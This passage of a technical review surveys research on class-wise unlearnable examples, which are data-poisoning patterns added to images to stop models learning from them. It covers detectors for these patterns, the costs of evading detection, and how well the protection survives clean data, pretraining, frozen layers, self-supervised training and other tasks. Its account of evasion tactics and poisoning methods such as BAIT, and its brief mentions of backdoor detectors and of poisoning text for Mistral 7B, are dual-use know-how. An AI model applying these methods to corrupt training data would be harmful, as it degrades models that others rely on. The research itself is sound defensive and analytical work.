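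None of the test images was clean, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate for ordinary photographs. Clean pictures would probably resemble those with faint added noise, because that noise hardly changes the sum along an edge. But night scenes and pictures with black borders might well cause false alarms.

The dark edge is also a by-product of the method, and the disruption does not depend on it. A publisher could mirror the picture at its borders before filtering, or crop the edges afterwards, which would remove most of the signal the detector relies on. Li, Wang and colleagues pair the detector with a defence that randomly distorts the flagged pictures. They also say that Zhu, Yu and Gao's method does not account for blur, but the full version of that paper includes the CUDA results above.

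### Signs inside the trained network

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, examine the trained network instead of the images. They record how strongly each neuron responds to many inputs and treat two neurons as close if their responses rise and fall together:

distance = 1 − correlation

The next step is to connect all neurons closer than some limit and gradually raise the limit. As the limit rises, loops of connected neurons appear and later fill in. The range of limits over which a loop survives is called its persistence. Loops with high persistence suggest groups of neurons that act together, as they might when a network takes a shortcut.

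Dolatabadi and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 and 70 on each of six marked versions. Average persistence differed between the clean group and every marked group, with p-values of almost zero.

A low p-value shows that the group averages differ, which isn't enough to classify a single network. With 70 networks per group, a difference of half a standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.004, but a threshold halfway between the averages would classify only 60% of networks correctly. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate for a single network. A trainer would also need clean networks of the same kind for comparison, and a trainer who has the clean data to train them has little need for this test.

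### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detection work has focused more on backdoors than on class-wise patterns. *SCR* (2026) compares training images with clean reference images. It found at least 98% of poisoned images in every setting tested, with an average false-alarm rate below 2% on each of three datasets, and removed no images from the clean versions of those datasets. These results don't directly apply to class-wise patterns, because a backdoor usually marks a minority of the images, while a class-wise pattern may cover a whole class, leaving no clean images in that class for the poisoned ones to stand out from.

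Yu, Zheng and colleagues found that two earlier backdoor detectors, TeCo and Deep k-NN, did poorly on unlearnable images. TeCo averaged 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about chance. Deep k-NN averaged 56.1% and often failed when marked images outnumbered clean ones.

False alarms can also depend on randomness in training. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) ran a detector on clean CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. Three runs flagged nothing, but the other two flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of the images. These false alarms matter when marked images are rare. If 1,000 of a million scraped images carry a pattern, a detector that finds them all and flags 3% of the rest will flag about 30 clean images for every marked one.

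### Faint to people, obvious to a simple model

People look at one picture at a time and pay attention to the object, so they don't notice a pattern that preserves the picture's visible features. A model can detect the pattern by comparing all the pictures of a class, because the pattern is consistent across them. This consistency also makes the pattern a good shortcut.

*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024), the paper that introduced D-VAE, derives this link for two classes whose features follow bell curves. For a single feature, the best classifier gives it a weight of

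w = (μ₀ − μ₁) / σ²

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class averages and σ is the spread within a class. Suppose an object feature differs by 0.3 between classes and has a spread of 0.25, which gives a weight of 4.8. A pattern that differs by only 0.06 but has a spread of 0.01 gets a weight of 600. If its spread grows to 0.1, the weight drops to 6, and the pattern has almost no advantage over the object. The publisher can't increase the difference between the classes much without making the pattern visible, so a faint pattern has to vary little within a class.

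A linear classifier can detect the pattern unless it is very faint. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured how well the classifier fitted CIFAR-10 images with 16 colour blocks. It reached 98.32% with a perturbation limit of 4/255, 89.06% at 2/255 and 67.85% at 1/255. Only the last result is below the 70% threshold, and at that limit each pixel value can change by at most one step out of 255.

Machines also detect other kinds of image protection better than people do. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a learned detector on pictures altered with Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that protect artwork from image generators without using class-wise patterns. The detector caught 93.8% of the Nightshade pictures and 50.0% of the Glaze ones.

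A publisher may want some people to recognise the poisoned data. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) adds a watermark that separates poisoned from clean images with a score of 0.9992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Masking the watermarked values reduced the score to 0.4998, but it also removed much of the disruption, raising the model's clean test accuracy from 9.06% to 60.71%.

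### What does it cost to avoid detection?

A publisher can try to evade detection by varying the pattern within a class. Autoregressive noise evades the linear classifier, the class average and iterative filtering, but the two-layer network and the brightness test still detect it. It also depends on fine detail that JPEG compression destroys. Less structured variation may stop the shortcut from working, as Yu and colleagues found when they replaced their patches with values drawn separately for each pixel.

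Sample-wise noise can also evade detection by a linear classifier, but it takes longer to compute. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier fitted robust error-minimising noise with only 40.25% accuracy, well below the threshold. The two-layer network still detected the noise, with 89.94% accuracy. Zhu, Yu and Gao needed about 50 hours to compute this type of noise for CIFAR-10, compared with three seconds for class-wise random noise.

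Blurring does not show up in the class average or cross the brightness test's threshold, but it visibly softens the picture, and a linear classifier can still fit the blurred images. Marking only some of the images hides the pattern from most of these tests but leaves the trainer clean images to learn from.

Not all recent designs are meant to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues built their 2026 perturbations so that linear models could easily link them to the labels. Simple Networks Detection tests for this property, so it would probably flag them.

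### When the shortcut is natural

None of these tests can distinguish a planted shortcut from one that occurs naturally in the data. If one hospital supplied all the pneumonia scans and its metal token always appears in the same corner, a linear classifier might use the token just as it would use a planted pattern. Product photographs with white backgrounds have almost no variance in the corners. Pictures of ships often include sky above the ship, so the average ship picture is blue at the top.

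Dolatabadi and colleagues observed this overlap directly in networks trained to recognise attributes such as blonde hair in celebrity portraits, where hair colour is correlated with gender. Loops were more persistent in ordinary networks, which relied on that correlation, than in networks trained to avoid it. For blonde hair, the average persistence of the top five loops was 0.138 in the ordinary networks and 0.088 in the others. The average was also higher in the ordinary networks for all nine other attributes. High persistence may therefore indicate either a planted pattern or a skewed dataset.

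A trainer who only wants a working model should take both seriously, since either can make the model fail on new pictures. Someone who wants to accuse a publisher of tampering needs better evidence, such as an original copy of a released picture. Subtracting the original from the released picture would show whether the suspected pattern was there before the release.

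## Does the pattern still work with some clean images, a pretrained model or another task?

In most experiments on class-wise patterns, every training image carries a pattern, the network starts from random weights, and its only task is to predict the labels. Many people who train networks may also have clean images, start from a pretrained network, or train without labels. Each of these differences gives the network another way to learn the objects.

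### Marking a random share of the images

Huang, Styborski and colleagues marked randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images with eight methods and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture. They also trained it on the remaining clean images alone.

| Share of images marked | Clean test accuracy, mixture (range over eight methods) | Clean test accuracy, clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.86% | 93.86% |
| 20% | 92.57–94.02% | 92.38% |
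| 40% | 91.16–92.72% | 91.74% |
| 60% | 89.89–90.94% | 87.84% |
| 80% | 85.70–88.11% | 77.36% |
| 100% | 10.39–32.53% | – |

When a fifth of the images are left clean, accuracy returns to between 85% and 89% for every method. The patterns may have stopped working, so that the network learns the objects from both marked and clean images. Or the network may learn them from the 10,000 clean images, with the marked ones adding little.

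To tell whether the patterns still work when some images are clean, the trainer needs to compare the accuracy from the mixture with the accuracy from the same clean images alone, which is 77.36%. The mixture should stay at that level if the marked images add nothing. If the patterns had stopped working, it should do about as well as a fully clean dataset, which reaches 93.86%.

Adding the marked images raises accuracy by 8 to 11 points, half to two thirds of the gain from adding clean images instead. When 80% of the images are marked, the mixture and the clean images alone don't perform similarly, although Huang, Styborski and colleagues describe them that way.

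Yu and colleagues made the same comparison and found a much smaller gain. Training on only the clean fifth of their images gave 86.5% accuracy, and adding the marked images gave 86.3% to 88.2%. When 90% of the images were marked, accuracy was 82.6% with the clean images alone and about 85% to 86% with the marked images added.

The two studies agree on the mixtures and differ mainly on how well a network does with 10,000 clean images. Training length may explain the difference. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, a fifth of the images means a fifth of the updates, so the network may be undertrained. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the clean images until the dataset regained its original size. Training on only the clean 40% then gave 88.56% accuracy, and adding the marked 60% barely helped. They also found that adding 45,000 marked images helped less than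 adding 5,000 clean ones. The second reading is therefore closer to the truth, although the marked images aren't completely useless.

The earlier example with two weights shows why. On a clean image the pattern measurement is zero, so only the object weight can reduce the loss. If a fifth of the images are clean, they keep raising that weight at about a fifth of the normal rate, long after the marked images have stopped contributing.

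Liu and colleagues' analysis extends this to deep networks. Marked and clean images give nearly orthogonal gradients, so a step on a mixture with 80% marked images lowers the loss on the clean ones by a fifth as much as a fully clean step. But a pass through the mixture has five times as many steps as a pass through the clean images alone, so the progress per pass is the same. The analysis covers only the loss on the clean training images, not accuracy on new images, which also depends on how many different clean images the network has seen. In their experiments, accuracy fell steeply once more than 80% of the images were marked, whether or not the marked images were included in training.

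*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a result that doesn't fit the others. A network trained on the clean half of a dataset reached 91.16% accuracy, but only 69.68% when the marked half was added. Marked images can lower accuracy in this way if their gradients point partly against those of the clean images. In Yu and colleagues' tests, adding marked images never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

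When a person's photographs are a small part of a large collection, marking them mostly keeps them from improving the model and usually does not damage it.

### Marking every image of some classes

The outcome is very different when the publisher marks whole classes. Yu and colleagues put their patches on every training image in one, three or five CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on clean test images fell to between 0.6% and 2.9% for the marked classes and stayed between 93.2% and 94.7% for the others. Error-minimising noise gave almost the same results.

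These scores are well below the 10% that guessing would give. In training, every bird carried the bird pattern and no other picture did, so the network learned to use the pattern to recognize birds. A clean bird lacks the pattern, so the network tends to assign it to another class. When Cai and colleagues marked only the birds in 2026, their network likewise assigned clean birds to other classes but rarely mistook other pictures for birds.

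Concentrating the marks in one class also lowers accuracy by a similar amount with far fewer marked images. Marking one class changes 10% of the images and, by Yu and colleagues' figures, lowers average accuracy over all ten classes to about 85.5%. Marking 80% of the images at random with the same patches lowered it to 86.3%.

The most realistic use for a single person is in face recognition, where each person is a class. Yu and colleagues marked every training photograph of 50 people in WebFace, which has 10,575 identities. The network recognised those 50 in 13.6% of clean test photographs, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. If the trainer also has unmarked photographs, such as old uploads or pictures taken by friends, the results for random marking suggest that much of the protection would disappear.

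### Starting from a pretrained network

Many developers take a pretrained network, which has already learned from a large image collection, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own pictures. This network already has features for the objects, so it can start linking those features to the labels before the pattern removes the loss.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 one by one with randomly initialized layers. Accuracy after training on marked images fell steadily as they replaced more layers. They also found that training on marked images moved the weights of a network trained from scratch only a little, but moved those of a pretrained network about as far as training on clean images did.

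In their main experiments, they started from ImageNet weights and trained all the layers. The table compares the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained this way with that of one trained from scratch. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Pattern | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
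| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% | 55.53% | 37.55% |
| Patches around a class centre | 13.54% | 54.20% | 36.98% | 38.91% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

Pretraining helps most when it has taught the network something relevant to the new task. Error-minimising noise had almost no effect on the network pretrained on ImageNet when the new task was CIFAR-100. It was much more disruptive on SVHN, probably because features learned from ImageNet's animals and objects are less useful for reading digits. The reverse test supports this explanation, as a network first trained on house numbers reached only 28.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise.

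The pretrained networks reached only 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points below a well-tuned ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The results therefore may not show how much accuracy a carefully fine-tuned network would recover.

BAIT, in the last row, is the class-wise method that Li, Xu and colleagues designed for this situation. The publisher works with a pretrained network and repeats two steps:

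1. Train the network briefly on marked images with their correct labels, as a trainer would.
2. Put the pattern of class j on an image of another class i, and adjust the pattern so that the network answers j.

Error-minimising noise only has to make an image of a cat easier to classify as a cat, but a pretrained network can already classify the image from the cat itself. BAIT's pattern has to make the network predict a wrong class, j, despite the visible cat. Class j is first the wrong class that the network finds most plausible, then a random class, and finally the least plausible one. With only the first stage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68%, and adding the other two lowered it to 14.40%.

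Using a pretrained network to compute the pattern isn't enough by itself to lower accuracy much. When Li, Xu and colleagues did this for error-minimising noise, accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. BAIT keeps every change within 8/255 but, like other faint patterns, is weakened by JPEG compression. Compression at quality 10 restored accuracy to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way.

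### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also freeze some of the pretrained layers, so that fine-tuning can't change them. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* compared different choices on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 with four blocks of layers:

| Pattern | From scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
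| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25% | 24.83% | 45.76% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early blocks helps the trainer most. The paper's explanation is that the early layers have learned to respond to broad shapes, where natural images have most of their energy, while the patterns are relatively strong in finer detail. The frozen layers weaken that detail before it reaches the layers that can still learn. In the first two blocks, the features of a clean image and its marked version had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

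This explanation fits autoregressive noise particularly well, because a network with frozen early layers can't adjust its first filters to detect the noise. Coarse patterns such as four colour blocks should be harder for the early layers to remove, but the paper didn't include them.

Noise computed against pretrained weights held accuracy to 28% when the trainer started from the same weights, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when the trainer started from others. The paper's own method instead keeps the correlations between early features close to those of a clean image, so that the change passes through the frozen layers. With ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, it held accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for error-minimising noise. This is a clear improvement, but a model with 33% accuracy has still learned something about the objects. Unlike BAIT, the method makes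 a separate perturbation for each image.

Pretraining also weakens shortcuts in text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained language model, on sentiment and toxicity tasks marked with RegText. Accuracy on three tasks fell from 89.20%, 99.20% and 93.89% to 78.80%, 87.60% and 76.08%. These drops of 10 to 18 points are small compared with the collapse in accuracy of an image classifier trained from scratch.

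### Training without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns features from images without using their labels. A common method, SimCLR, makes two copies of each image and randomly crops, flips and recolours them. It trains the network to produce similar features for the two copies and different features for different images. The trainer then uses labels to fit a linear classifier to the features.

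A class-wise pattern has much less to offer such a network. Predicting the label earns it nothing during the main stage of training, and a mark that all cats share doesn't help to tell one cat from another. Huang, Styborski and colleagues add that the network learns to ignore whatever the random alterations distort, and this includes most patterns. They tested this with SimCLR and a ResNet-18:

| Pattern | CIFAR-10, with labels | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 100 ImageNet classes, SimCLR |
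|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 90.55% | 70.96% |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.53% | 88.45% | 50.02% |
| Patches around a class centre | 21.47% | 88.87% | 62.06% |
| One recoloured pixel | 27.24% | 87.79% | 62.22% |
| Autoregressive noise | 10.95% | 86.86% | – |
| Class-wise blur (CUDA) | 21.89% | 66.58% | 26.12% |
| Blur with partial restoration (IRP) | 10.39% | 43.24% | 9.30% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 93.59% | 73.08% | 18.76% |

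Most patterns leave accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 85%. The two blur methods reduce it more because a filter affects the whole image and survives cropping, flipping and colour changes. IRP also kept accuracy on the ImageNet classes between 7.82% and 11.6% when models were trained with three other self-supervised methods.

Contrastive poisoning, in the last row, generates noise specifically to disrupt this kind of training. It works well, especially on the larger images, but has almost no effect on ordinary training with labels. A publisher who doesn't know which method the trainer will use would therefore do better with IRP.

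Self-supervised learning is also a strong countermeasure. It restores accuracy to 87.79% against the single-pixel pattern, which adversarial training can't undo. When the images are clean, it lowers accuracy by about three points.

### Using the images for another task

A publisher can't control what trainers use the pictures for. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) used Taskonomy, a dataset that pairs each image with answers for many vision tasks. They marked the images with error-minimising noise, a recoloured pixel or autoregressive noise, then trained a network on four tasks at once: recognising the type of scene, finding distinctive points, estimating the distance to each part of the scene, and dividing the picture into regions.

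The patterns caused no significant drop in performance on any of the four tasks, and the changes were close to random variation. Patterns computed for one task also did little damage when the network trained on another.

The patterns failed on distance and regions because a mark that depends only on the class contains no information about how far away each pixel is, which differs from picture to picture. It is more surprising that the network still learned scene recognition, since the patterns are designed to disrupt classification. One likely reason is that the other three tasks force the shared layers to learn about the contents of the picture, and the classifier can then use those features. Ye and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the tasks pull the same weights in different directions, so a perturbation can't make all of them unlearnable together. They also suggest that the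 perturbations may be more fragile than the images.

### Recovering accuracy after training

Clean test accuracy measures a network only at its final weights, so Ye and colleagues proposed a measure that also covers nearby weights. They search each layer for the small weight change that most alters the training loss, and count how many parameters remain sensitive. With one recoloured pixel on CIFAR-10, the count was 0.157 times that of a clean-trained network, which suggests that most of the network had stopped learning. On 100 ImageNet classes, the ratio was 1.430, even though the network classified only 3.30% of clean test images correctly. The measure therefore can't replace test accuracy as a guide to disruption.

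Zhang, Xia and colleagues trained networks on marked images, then used gradient steps to look for nearby weights that work better on clean images, with a limit on the L2 size of the change. They tested six kinds of perturbation, three of them class-wise: error-minimising noise, one recoloured pixel and Provably Unlearnable Examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially as they relaxed the limit, so they call the protection shallow.

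Some patterns seemed to resist this recovery on ImageNet pictures because they had disrupted training less to begin with, which left little accuracy to recover. A ResNet-18 trained on images with the one-pixel pattern scored 56.86%, compared with 63.42% for clean training.

A small change in the weights doesn't prove that the network had already learned about the objects, because the search needs information about clean images and the network may learn from them. Running the same search from random weights would be a useful baseline. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a similar baseline when they retrained only the last layer. Their results differed greatly between patterns, so the amount a trainer can recover from what the network has already learned probably depends on the pattern.

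Recovery can also happen by accident. A publisher who discovers misuse may ask the trainer to remove the marked images from the model, and one common way is to fine-tune it on the remaining data. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried this on networks trained with classes that were 90% marked and 10% clean. With a badly chosen learning rate, fine-tuning made the networks better at recognising the clean originals of the images it was meant to remove.
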